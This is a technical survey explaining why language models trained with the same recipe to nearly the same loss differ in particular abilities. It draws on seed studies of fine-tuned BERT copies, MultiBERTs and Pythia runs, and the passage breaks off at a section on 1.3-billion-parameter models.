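# How Language Models Trained Alike to the Same Loss Differ in Specific Abilities

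## What equal loss fixes and what it leaves open

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. Developers track its training mainly by its loss, a number that measures how poorly it predicts ordinary text. Two models can share an architecture, training data and a final loss and still differ in particular abilities, because training involves random choices that affect the finished model. In a well-known case, 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, all trained further on one task in the same way, scored nearly alike on ordinary test sentences but very differently on sentences where a crude shortcut gives the wrong answer. The size of such differences, and the kinds of behaviour they appear in, matter for predicting what a particular model will be able to do.

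### Pretraining and its loss

Training begins with pretraining. A program cuts a large collection of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) step by step, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the pretraining loss is the average negative log-probability of the next token:

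L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, T

Here p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to the token at position t, given all the tokens before it. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. A token the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 nats to the sum, and one it gave a probability of 1 in 100 adds 4.6. A lower loss is better. Researchers normally measure the loss on held-out text, which comes from the same source as the training text but isn't used in training.

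Language models are usually trained further after pretraining. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model on a narrower task, and post-training combines fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (training by reward) to turn it into an assistant. Equal pretraining loss therefore describes only the first stage of an assistant's training.

### What the seed decides

A recipe is everything the developer fixes in advance: architecture, data, length of training, and hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each adjustment to the weights). A random number generator determines the rest, and the seed is the number that starts it. Usually the seed determines both the initialization (the random weights the model has before training) and the data order (the order in which the training examples are used). A training run carries out a recipe once, from start to finish, and produces one set of weights.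 A checkpoint is a copy of the weights from one point in a run.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is a good public example. It adds nine training runs to Pythia, an open family of language models, at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters (roughly, the model's weights). Each size now has ten runs, each with a different random seed and 154 checkpoints.

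Studies use the word "seed" to mean different things. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026), changing the seed changes both the initial weights and the part of the corpus the model reads, so runs with different seeds train on different data, not just the same data in a different order. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, the seed sets how the data is shuffled and some starting values of a small adapter, the extra weights that fine-tuning adjusts. *Signal and Noise* (2025) gives each source of variation its own name. Seed noise is the standard deviation of a score across runs with different initializations, and data-order noise is the same quantity across runs with different data orders. Checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise is the scatter over the last few checkpoints of a single run, and it takes much less compute to measure because it needs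 no second run.

Whether the initialization or the data order varies seems to matter little for the loss itself. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs under each of three conditions for a model with 300 million parameters and 200 million training tokens. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initialization changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources acted independently, their variances would add and the last figure would be about 0.0105. The lower measured value fits the paper's reading that a small disturbance of either kind already produces most of the spread. However, five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the three figures may not really differ.

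### The scaling law

Developers predict the loss of a large model from the losses of smaller ones by means of a scaling law. The usual form comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who drew on more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because text is never completely predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's finite size, however well it is trained, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. Researchers fit the five constants E, A, B, a and b to measured losses. The exponents a and b determine how quickly the extra losses shrink as N and D grow. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026)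 estimates them at 0.28 and 0.25, so doubling N reduces A/N^a by about 18% and doubling D reduces B/D^b by about 16%.

The form is an approximation. Ajroldi and colleagues found that it fitted poorly at the extremes of size and data, and that its loss predictions for a held-out model of 1.7 billion parameters had a root-mean-square error of 0.0174. A variant in which the two terms interact, L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k, reduced the error to 0.0056. It also lowered the estimate of E from 1.42 to 1.03, which is a reason to be cautious about treating E as a measured property of language.

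Whichever form is used, its only inputs are N and D. It therefore predicts the same loss for two runs of the same recipe, and any difference between them counts as error in the fit. This matters little for predicting loss. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) reports the final losses of a standard model trained with two seeds: 2.6234 and 2.6144 nats at 191 million parameters, and 2.4198 and 2.4257 at 374 million. The seeds differ by less than 0.01 nats at each size, while moving from the smaller model to the larger one, with proportionally more training text, lowers the loss by about 0.2 nats.

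### How an average can hide a skill

Even a difference of 0.01 nats is large next to what a narrow skill contributes to the average loss. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and lacking it raises a model's loss by 2 nats on each such token. That is a serious deficit, since the model gives the right token only about a seventh of the probability it would with the skill. But the average loss rises by just 2/100,000, or 0.00002 nats.

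Sengupta measured the loss of 16 variants of a small model with about 51 million active parameters (those used for any one token), with two seeds for each variant except one, which had five. The pooled standard deviation between runs was 0.0036 nats, 180 times the loss added by the missing skill. Ajroldi and colleagues trained a model of 50 million parameters under five seeds and found a similar figure after subtracting the noise from using a finite validation set. With larger learning rates or smaller batches, the spread in their runs was up to three times as great.

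| Study | Model and training text | What varied between runs | Standard deviation of the loss | Multiple of 0.00002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 50M parameters, 6B tokens | initialization and data order | 0.0027 | about 130 |
| Sengupta | 51M active parameters, 300M tokens | initialization and stretch of corpus | 0.0036 | 180 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300M parameters, 200M tokens | initialization and data order | 0.0082 | 410 |

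A skill worth 2 nats per relevant token would have to matter for about one token in 550 before its absence raised the loss by one of Sengupta's standard deviations. Two models with exactly the same loss could still differ in a skill, because a model can make up for 0.00002 nats with a tiny advantage on common words.

The missing skill can still be detected. The validation set of Ajroldi and colleagues holds about 838 million tokens, and a skill of the assumed rarity would matter for about 8,400 of them. A gap of 2 nats on those tokens is easy to see for anyone who knows which ones to look at, but the average loss mixes them with all the others.

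The example is only arithmetic, but there is evidence that real models differ in this way. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds, token by token. The models came to agree faster and more reliably on frequent tokens and function words than on rare tokens and content words. Frequent tokens make up much of running text, so models that agree on them can have nearly the same average loss while still disagreeing about rare ones.

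Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed one simple skill through the Pythia runs. The prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and a model has the skill if its most probable next token is 9. The skill appeared abruptly, at different points in training for different seeds, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. At both 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds acquired it.

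### Averages, answers and rules

Two runs can differ in their average score on a benchmark, in their answers to individual questions, or in the rule they apply to inputs unlike anything in training. They can agree on one of these and differ on the others.

Benchmark averages tend to vary least between runs. Papers usually measure this variation as the run-to-run spread, the standard deviation of a score over runs of one recipe, though many give the range instead when there are only two or three runs. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of tasks, a range of 0.5 points. On BLiMP, which tests only grammar, the range was 1.6 points.

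In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) did something similar on a much larger scale. They trained models of 8 billion and 30 billion parameters three times each, using the same recipe and a trillion tokens per run. At each size, the final losses were within 0.07% of each other. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had a relative range of 2.2% for the smaller model and 0.9% for the larger. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the relative ranges were 9.8% and 6.3%, or roughly three points for each model. Percentage differences in loss and in score are not strictly comparable, but closely matched losses did not guarantee closely matched scores on every test. Agrusa and colleagues point out that three runs can easily understate the true range.

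This spread is different from sampling error, which is the uncertainty that comes from a benchmark's limited number of questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* puts the sampling error of its 1,000-question test at ±3.4 points and the variation from training at roughly twice that.

Two models with the same average score can also miss different questions. If each answers 60% of 1,000 questions correctly, each misses 400, and the two sets of 400 need not overlap at all. Item-level agreement is often measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy was largely consistent across seeds at each model size, but kappa between seeds settled at only about 0.5. With four options and evenly spread answers, that would mean two models choose the same answer on about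 five questions in eight. Some of the disagreement presumably comes from guessing, since many of the questions are too hard for models this small.

The rule a model applies becomes visible only on unfamiliar inputs. Test examples from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution, and those from a different source are called out-of-distribution. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on additions of limited length, using hundreds of seeds, and then tested them on longer ones. At many model sizes the results were bimodal, meaning they clustered around a low value and a high one, with few runs in between. An average describes such results poorly. If half the runs score 5% and half score 95%, the mean is 50%, but no run scores near it. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing scoring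 with a continuous measure based on the loss of the worst-predicted token, so the scoring alone had not created them.

This situation is an example of underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a recipe underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with systematically misleading training data, in which, for example, an irrelevant mark accompanies the right answer in the training set but not in practice. One would expect every run on such data to show the same defect. Under underspecification, the defects vary from run to run, even if only the seed has changed, and a single run can't reveal that variation.

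### What researchers mean by "equal loss"

Writers use "equal loss" loosely, and a reported difference between models is hard to interpret until one knows what was actually equal.

In the strict sense of equal loss, researchers measure each model's pretraining loss and compare models whose losses fall within a certain band, even if their recipes differ. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that capabilities depend only on loss when the pretraining data stay the same. To support this, they plotted accuracy on several tasks against loss for two transformer designs, and the points fell on a common trend. This evidence is about averages. Two seeds could follow the same accuracy trend and still agree with each other at a kappa of 0.5, or apply different rules to unfamiliar inputs, so the claim conflicts less with the seed studies than it first appears to.

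The width of the band also matters. Going by Sengupta's figure, the loss difference between two runs of one recipe has a standard deviation of about 0.005 nats, so a much narrower band would exclude many such pairs. A band of 0.2 nats would include both sizes of the standard model in *Loopback Transformer*.

Other studies, including much of D'Amour and colleagues' work, match models on in-distribution accuracy. This doesn't guarantee equal loss, because two models can get the same share of answers right while giving those answers quite different probabilities.

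Many seed studies hold only the training recipe fixed. It is usually reasonable to expect the resulting models to reach equal loss, but they can fail to. Two of the ten Pythia runs at 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in their training loss and did worse than the other eight on the benchmarks. We can learn about unstable training by comparing one of those two with a normal run, but very little about how abilities differ at the same loss.

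## One pretrained model, fine-tuned many times

Pretraining a language model many times is expensive, so much of the early evidence on differences between runs comes from fine-tuning copies of one pretrained model on the same task, changing only the seed. The seed affects only the initial weights of a small new output layer and the order of the fine-tuning examples.

### A hundred copies of BERT

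McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on natural language inference. In this task, a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis (implies that it is true), contradicts it or does neither. The training pairs came from MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 labelled examples. In one example, the hypothesis "You have never outwitted me" contradicts the premise "You outwitted me".

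Each copy started as the same pretrained BERT with a classifier on top, a single layer that converts BERT's activations into one of the three labels. Fine-tuning adjusted both BERT and the classifier over three passes through the data. The runs differed only in the classifier's initial weights and the order of the data.

For the in-distribution test, McCoy and colleagues used 9,815 MNLI pairs that were not used in training. For the out-of-distribution test, they used HANS, a set of sentence pairs that *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced to expose three shortcuts. A model using the lexical overlap shortcut assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made up only of words in it. This fails on a pair such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The subsequence shortcut applies only when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch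 of words from the premise, and the constituent shortcut only when it is a complete grammatical unit in the premise. HANS has 30 types of pair with 1,000 examples each. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the types and the wrong answer for the other half. HANS merges "contradicts" and "neither" into one label, so guessing scores 50%.

Few training examples in MNLI contradict these shortcuts. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found 2,158 training pairs in which lexical overlap gives the right answer and 261, less than 0.1% of the training set, in which it gives the wrong one. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could get them right by learning to handle negation and still use the shortcut for all other pairs.

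### Nearly equal on MNLI, far apart on HANS

All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but two copies gave different labels to 6.9% of the sentence pairs on average. All 100 were right on 6,526 pairs and wrong on 526, some of which have doubtful labels. On each of the remaining 2,763 pairs (28%), some copies were right and others were wrong.

The differences were far larger on HANS. The table shows accuracy on six types of pair where the premise does not entail the hypothesis, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

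| Type of pair | Example | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw → The banker called the tourists | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
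| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |
| Clause after "if" or "unless" | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor → The senators ran | 14% | 70% | 41% | 12 points |

With 1,000 pairs of each type, sampling error has a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points, so it can't explain standard deviations of 12 to 18 points.

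Scores on other parts of HANS hardly varied between copies. Where a shortcut gives the right answer, every copy averaged at least 93% for each of the three shortcuts. No copy scored above 4% on passives. The low passive scores look like a defect in the recipe all the copies share, which repeated runs can't remove, whereas the swap results look like underspecification.

McCoy and colleagues sort HANS into six broad categories and describe the copies' results on five of them as reasonably consistent. One of the five contains the pairs on which the constituent shortcut fails, and the copies' averages on it ranged from 3% to 24%. But this category includes the clauses after "if" and "unless", on which the copies ranged from 14% to 70%. The category average looks fairly stable mainly because nearly every copy fails on some of the other types in it.

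Even the best copy was far from mastering the swap, since 66% is only moderately better than guessing. On a sample of HANS, three linguists averaged 97% and crowdworkers 76%. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had originally tested one fine-tuned BERT, which scored 0% on the swap and 39% on conjunctions. The 100 runs show that this model was an unlucky draw from a wide distribution, so its scores alone can't establish that BERT fine-tuned on MNLI ignores who did what to whom.

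### Earlier results on artificial tasks

McCoy, Min and Linzen cite three studies from 2018 that had found similar variation in recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time. Those networks were small and trained from scratch on artificial data.

In *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018) trained 50 networks to replace each symbol in a sequence with a short string of other symbols. The training sequences had 5 to 10 symbols and no repeats. On new sequences of the same kind, every network scored between 99.7% and 99.9%. On sequences of 11 to 15 symbols, scores ranged from 0.15% to 97.6%. Networks that handled long sequences well tended to do worse on sequences with repeated symbols (a correlation of −0.71), so the networks did not simply divide into good and bad ones.

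*Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2018) trained networks to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules equally well: move the main verb's auxiliary to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My walrus that will eat can giggle", the first rule correctly begins the question with "can", while the second, simpler rule begins it with "will". The experiment covered six network designs and two versions of the language, with 100 initializations for each combination. Within each design, the preference for the correct rule often varied considerably with the initialization. In one design, most networks scored low, but one was almost perfect.

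Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) did the most runs. In *Memorize or generalize?*, they trained 50,000 networks to apply two lookup tables in succession, and about 2% scored above 80% on combinations of task and input that they had not seen. Liška and colleagues then took one of the most successful initializations and one of the least successful and retrained each 1,000 times. The two sets of results were similar, which suggests that the differences in success came from the order of the training examples rather than the initialization.

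In these experiments, the researchers deliberately left out the examples that would have settled the question. MNLI is ordinary English that nobody had filtered this way, yet the BERT copies still diverged.

### Initialization, data order and failed runs

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) separated the two sources of randomness in BERT fine-tuning more systematically. They used the larger version of BERT, which has 340 million parameters, only 2,048 of them in the new output layer. For each of three small tasks, they combined each of 25 initializations of that layer with each of 25 data orders. For a larger task they combined 15 with 15, bringing the total to 2,100 runs.

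Initialization and data order contributed about equally. On a paraphrase task with 3,700 training examples, scores had a standard deviation of 6.1 points over all 625 runs. Fixing either seed reduced it only to 5.8 or 5.9 points. If the two had made equal and independent contributions, fixing one would have reduced it to about 4.3. Most of the spread therefore came from particular combinations of initialization and data order, so knowing only one of them does little to help predict a run's score. Similarly, changing either source alone produced nearly the full spread in the pretraining losses discussed earlier.

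Dodge and colleagues found that some initializations were better than others on average. One ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last. This differs from Liška and colleagues' result, though the two experiments have little in common beyond the question they addressed.

Unlike the differences on HANS, many of the differences among these 2,100 runs came from failed training. On the three small tasks, some runs diverged and ended up little better than always giving the most common answer, and on two of those tasks the scores were clearly bimodal. On the larger task, with 67,000 training examples, the standard deviation was only 0.28 points. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) traces the instability to two problems. The first is vanishing gradients early in training, where the signal that adjusts the weights becomes so weak that the model stops learning. The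 second is that runs that fit the training data almost equally well differ in accuracy on new examples. A more careful training procedure made fine-tuning much more stable. Only the second problem is relevant to models that are equally good by the usual measure. McCoy, Min and Linzen's copies show this problem without the first, because none of the 100 runs failed.

On small tasks, researchers can also mistake luck for progress. On a textual inference task with 2,500 training examples, the best of Dodge and colleagues' 625 runs scored 77.3%, about 7 points above earlier published results for the same model. Some of this gain probably comes from chance in the evaluation as well as in training, since they picked the best run using only 277 validation examples.

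More recent work repeats the pattern with RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the large version with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point, yet two runs gave different answers to 5% of the questions on average. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the standard deviation was 2.8 points and two runs differed on 21% of the items on average. The paper highlights a paraphrase task, reporting that the runs averaged 90% accuracy but that two runs were both right on only 52% of the items. That can't be correct, because two runs that are each right on 90% of the items must both be right on at least 80%. The BoolQ and WiC figures are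 consistent with one another and also show that runs disagree on individual items, though to a lesser extent.

### Separate regions of the loss surface

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggested an explanation for the variation on HANS. One can picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which each location is a complete set of model weights, and training moves downhill. If the landscape has many low points that are equally good on MNLI, small random differences in initialization and data order determine which one a run reaches.

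Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined this landscape using the same 100 models. Their method was to blend the weights of two models, θ_A and θ_B, in varying proportions:

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

At α = 0.5, for example, every weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the two models. Two models with equal loss are linearly connected if the loss nowhere along this line rises above its value at the ends. If it does rise, there is a barrier between them, whose height is the largest value over α of

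L(θ(α)) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)]

Here L is the fine-tuned model's loss on MNLI pairs, not its pretraining loss. Juneja and colleagues computed L in steps of one tenth along the line between each pair of models, using a random sample of 512 examples. They measured the distance between two models as the highest barrier on any segment of the line, which they call the convexity gap, and used these distances to sort the models into two groups.

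The smaller group had 12 models and the larger one 88. On the lexical overlap pairs where the shortcut fails, the smaller group averaged 9.6% accuracy and the larger group 30.1%. Their MNLI accuracies were 83.9% and 84.4%. The models in the smaller group behaved roughly as if each sentence were an unordered bag of words. Those in the larger group were more sensitive to grammatical structure, but they were also more likely to make the error of treating any complete clause from the premise as true. The two groups therefore differ in the kind of mistake they make, and the larger one is not better in every respect.

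The group sizes, means and standard deviations imply that group membership accounts for only about 30% of the variance in scores on the lexical overlap pairs. Scores within the larger group had a standard deviation of 11 points. Some of the remaining variance may reflect how readily a copy answers "entailment" to any pair, because Juneja and colleagues found that copies that did better on the pairs that break a shortcut tended to do worse on the pairs that fit it.

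They also followed models during fine-tuning on a second task, recognizing duplicate questions. Models near the boundary between the groups sometimes drifted towards the larger group, but those well inside either group became more settled in it as training went on. Longer training would therefore not have moved most of them to the other strategy.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the picture of separate regions. The barriers exist only along straight lines, and Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths of nearly constant loss between the groups. The groups also differ slightly but consistently on MNLI itself, by about 2.5 standard deviations, so the models are not perfectly matched. On the duplicate-question task, the groups differed more clearly in ordinary accuracy than on the out-of-distribution test. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, 47 of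 48 models fell into one group, and the one model outside it generalized best.

The grouping may also be specific to this pretrained model. RoBERTa copies fine-tuned on MNLI did much better on the lexical overlap pairs and showed no clear groups. With BERT, the two groups largely disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the classifier alone before training the whole model. This suggests that the randomly initialized classifier in ordinary fine-tuning helps push a run into one region or the other.

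### A larger model in 2026

Fine-tuning runs still differ from one another in larger models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, researchers at Sophea AI fine-tuned a Qwen model with 36 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active, to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point range was roughly twice the test's sampling error and larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured.

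The weak run lost ability unevenly. It scored 35.6% on logic problems, against 56.2% and 54.0% for the other two runs. This gap accounts for most of the drop in its overall score if that score weights logic, mathematics and commonsense equally. The weak run also left out the requested final answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, and a model can lose credit for sound reasoning when that line is missing. Other behaviour barely changed. All three runs reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning traces were 132, 148 and 152 words long.

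The standard deviation of 4.4 points comes from only three runs, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.3 to 27.7. Assuming 4.4 is correct, the researchers calculated that they would need about 11 runs of each recipe to reliably detect a difference of 6.3 points and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points, but they did not have the resources for either.

### What repeated fine-tuning cannot show

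These experiments match models on the wrong quantity for a question about pretraining loss. McCoy, Min and Linzen's copies of BERT had nearly equal accuracy on MNLI, the fine-tuning task. Their pretraining loss was identical before fine-tuning only because they were all the same model. BERT was also pretrained differently from current language models, to fill in hidden words rather than to predict the next token.

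The most detailed evidence is old. It comes from the large BERT experiments of 2019 and 2020, and the RoBERTa results suggest that longer pretraining can change the pattern. Better fine-tuning data may change it too. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, BERT did very well on HANS. The Greek study uses a much larger, newer model, but it has only three runs and no test like HANS that isolates the rule a model has learned.

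Most importantly, all the copies in each experiment start from the same pretraining run, so the differences between them don't include any variation that arises in pretraining. McCoy, Min and Linzen expected that repeating the pretraining might make the models vary even more, and *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment in which the pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed.

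## Language models pretrained several times from scratch

Researchers who repeat pretraining usually do between three and 25 runs of one recipe. Most of these studies use models that predict the next token, as current language models do.

### Twenty-five copies of BERT

D'Amour and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in their work on underspecification. They tested several pretrained models with BERT's architecture on HANS and other stress tests, which are sets of examples designed to expose particular weaknesses. The models' performance differed substantially.

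That was awkward for research on BERT, because most of the thousands of papers on its performance relied on the few sets of weights that developers had released.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, therefore pretrained the smaller, "base" version of BERT 25 times, changing the seed for both the initialization and the data order. Each run took two million steps of 256 sequences of up to 512 tokens, or about 260 billion tokens, counting repeats, from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each of eight language-understanding tasks and averaged the five scores, which removes much of the variation due to fine-tuning.

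On most tasks, the original BERT scored somewhere between the worst and the best of the 25 new runs. However, it beat all of them at recognizing duplicate questions, and it did worse than they did on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. The new runs used a later version of the text, longer sequences at the start of training and a different number of steps, so these two gaps may come partly from the changes in recipe and not only from the seed.

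Sellam and colleagues also proposed a way to calculate the uncertainty in such experiments, called the Multi-Bootstrap. It draws 25 models at random from the original 25, allowing repeats, and draws a new test set from the old one in the same way. It then computes the drawn models' average score on the drawn questions. After many repetitions, the scatter of these averages shows how much the result depends on which models and questions the researchers happened to have. Redrawing the models as well as the questions gives an error bar for the training recipe, not just for one particular set of weights.

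The method works best when researchers can compare models in pairs. To test a change to BERT, they can apply it to each of the 25 models and look at the 25 differences in score. If a seed raises a model's score both with and without the change, that effect cancels out in the difference.

### Ten models with 7 billion parameters

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, did the same for a much larger model. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with the architecture of Llama 2, Meta's open model family, on 210 billion tokens each. The models differed only in their initialization and read the same data in the same order. The researchers saved and tested 21 checkpoints from each run.

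The table shows some of their benchmarks. The mean scores come from the end of training, while the run-to-run spread is an average over the 21 checkpoints. The last column gives the sampling error as a standard error, converted from the paper's 95% intervals.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Mean score | Run-to-run spread | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | choosing a plausible continuation | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 points | 0.47 points |
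| MMLU, answers as text | knowledge of many subjects | 14,042 | 37.5% | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| MMLU, answers as letters | the same questions | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| PIQA | physical common sense | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.41 | 1.02 |
| TriviaQA | factual recall | 11,313 | 42.7% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | varied reasoning tasks | 6,511 | 29.1% | 0.87 | 0.55 |
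| HumanEval | writing short programs | 164 | 11.9% | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| COPA | choosing a cause or effect | 100 | 78.8% | 2.15 | 4.23 |

The spread was about five times as large on HumanEval as on HellaSwag. HumanEval is a much shorter test, so this doesn't by itself show that programming ability depends more on the seed than common sense does. One HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points, so a spread of 1.1 points amounts to fewer than two problems. At the last checkpoint alone, the spread was 1.75 points on HumanEval, or about three problems, and 0.12 points on HellaSwag.

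The question format also affects the scores and how much they vary between models. MMLU questions normally list four options, and the model answers with a letter. After training on 210 billion tokens, the ten models scored little better than chance this way. When Madaan and colleagues instead compared the probabilities the models gave to the text of each answer, the mean score rose by almost 12 points and the spread fell by more than half. The models had evidently learned some of the material but could not yet use it in the usual format.

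Part of the spread comes from marking each answer as right or wrong. If two options are nearly tied, a tiny change in their probabilities can flip the answer. Madaan and colleagues therefore also scored the models on the probabilities themselves. On COPA, the mean divided by the standard deviation rose from 39 to 662. This overstates the improvement, because chance alone would give an average of one half on a test with two options. If we subtract one half from both means, the ratio still rises from 14 to about 46, a large gain in precision.

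### Fifty Pythia runs and their answers

Van der Wal and colleagues trained smaller models in their fifty runs, but each run processed about 300 billion tokens. The seed set both the initialization and how the training program joined documents into sequences, so no two runs used exactly the same sequences.

The steady accuracy across seeds is less informative on four of the eight tasks, because every model did about as well as guessing, and models that all guess will have similar averages. These tasks are ARC-Challenge, two tests of resolving ambiguous pronouns, and a test of logical reasoning. The steady accuracy on the other four tasks, where every model beat chance, is better evidence of stability.

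To find out whether the models also gave the same answers, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In a simplified case where we record only whether each answer is right or wrong, suppose two models each get 60% of the questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the questions and both wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so they would agree on 52%. A kappa of 0.5 puts them halfway between 52% and full agreement, at 76%. They differ on the other 24%, so on a test with 1,000 questions, each model is right on 120 that the other gets wrong.

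Van der Wal and colleagues actually compared the options the models chose, so two models that pick different wrong answers count as disagreeing. They also compared each run only with the run that used seed 0, so the typical value of about 0.5 depends partly on how typical that run was.

The same example shows how averages can stay steady while answers change. Suppose chance alone decides which of the two models is right on each of the 240 questions where they differ. The gap between their totals then has a standard deviation of √240, or about 15 questions, which is 1.5 points. A longer test brings the averages closer together even if the models disagree just as often. With 10,000 questions and the same kappa, they would differ on 2,400, but the standard deviation of the gap would be only 49 questions, or 0.5 points.

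Kappa between the Pythia runs reached about 0.7 around step 1,000, when accuracy was only beginning to rise. It then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed near that level until training ended at step 143,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak came from all the models choosing the same wrong answer by default. Over the rest of training, each run agreed more and more with its own final answers but not with the other runs, so each seems to have settled on its own set of answers.

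The differences were less visible inside the models. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' representations (the internal activations that encode an input) to identify linguistic information, such as parts of speech and the names of people and places. The classifiers' results were similar across seeds. Two models can apparently encode much the same information about a sentence and still answer a question about it differently.

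### The two unstable runs

Van der Wal and colleagues classed only two runs in the whole collection as outliers, and these were the two Pythia runs with loss spikes, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters. To find outliers, they standardized the final accuracies on the four tasks where all models beat chance and looked for runs more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size.

The two outlier runs went wrong before their benchmark scores fell. Van der Wal and colleagues computed statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size and variance, and fitted a statistical model that sorts checkpoints into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in a regular order. The two outliers entered one state too early, skipped the next, and later returned to an earlier state. A version fitted only to the smaller Pythia models, excluding the smallest, could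 also identify the two bad runs. However, it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict the final scores reliably, so it would not have saved much computing time.

These runs belong in any estimate of how often a recipe goes wrong, but not in a comparison at equal loss.

### Larger swings at 1.3 billion parameters

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a Llama-style model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using eight random seeds, to learn how large an improvement had to be to be meaningful when comparing model architectures.

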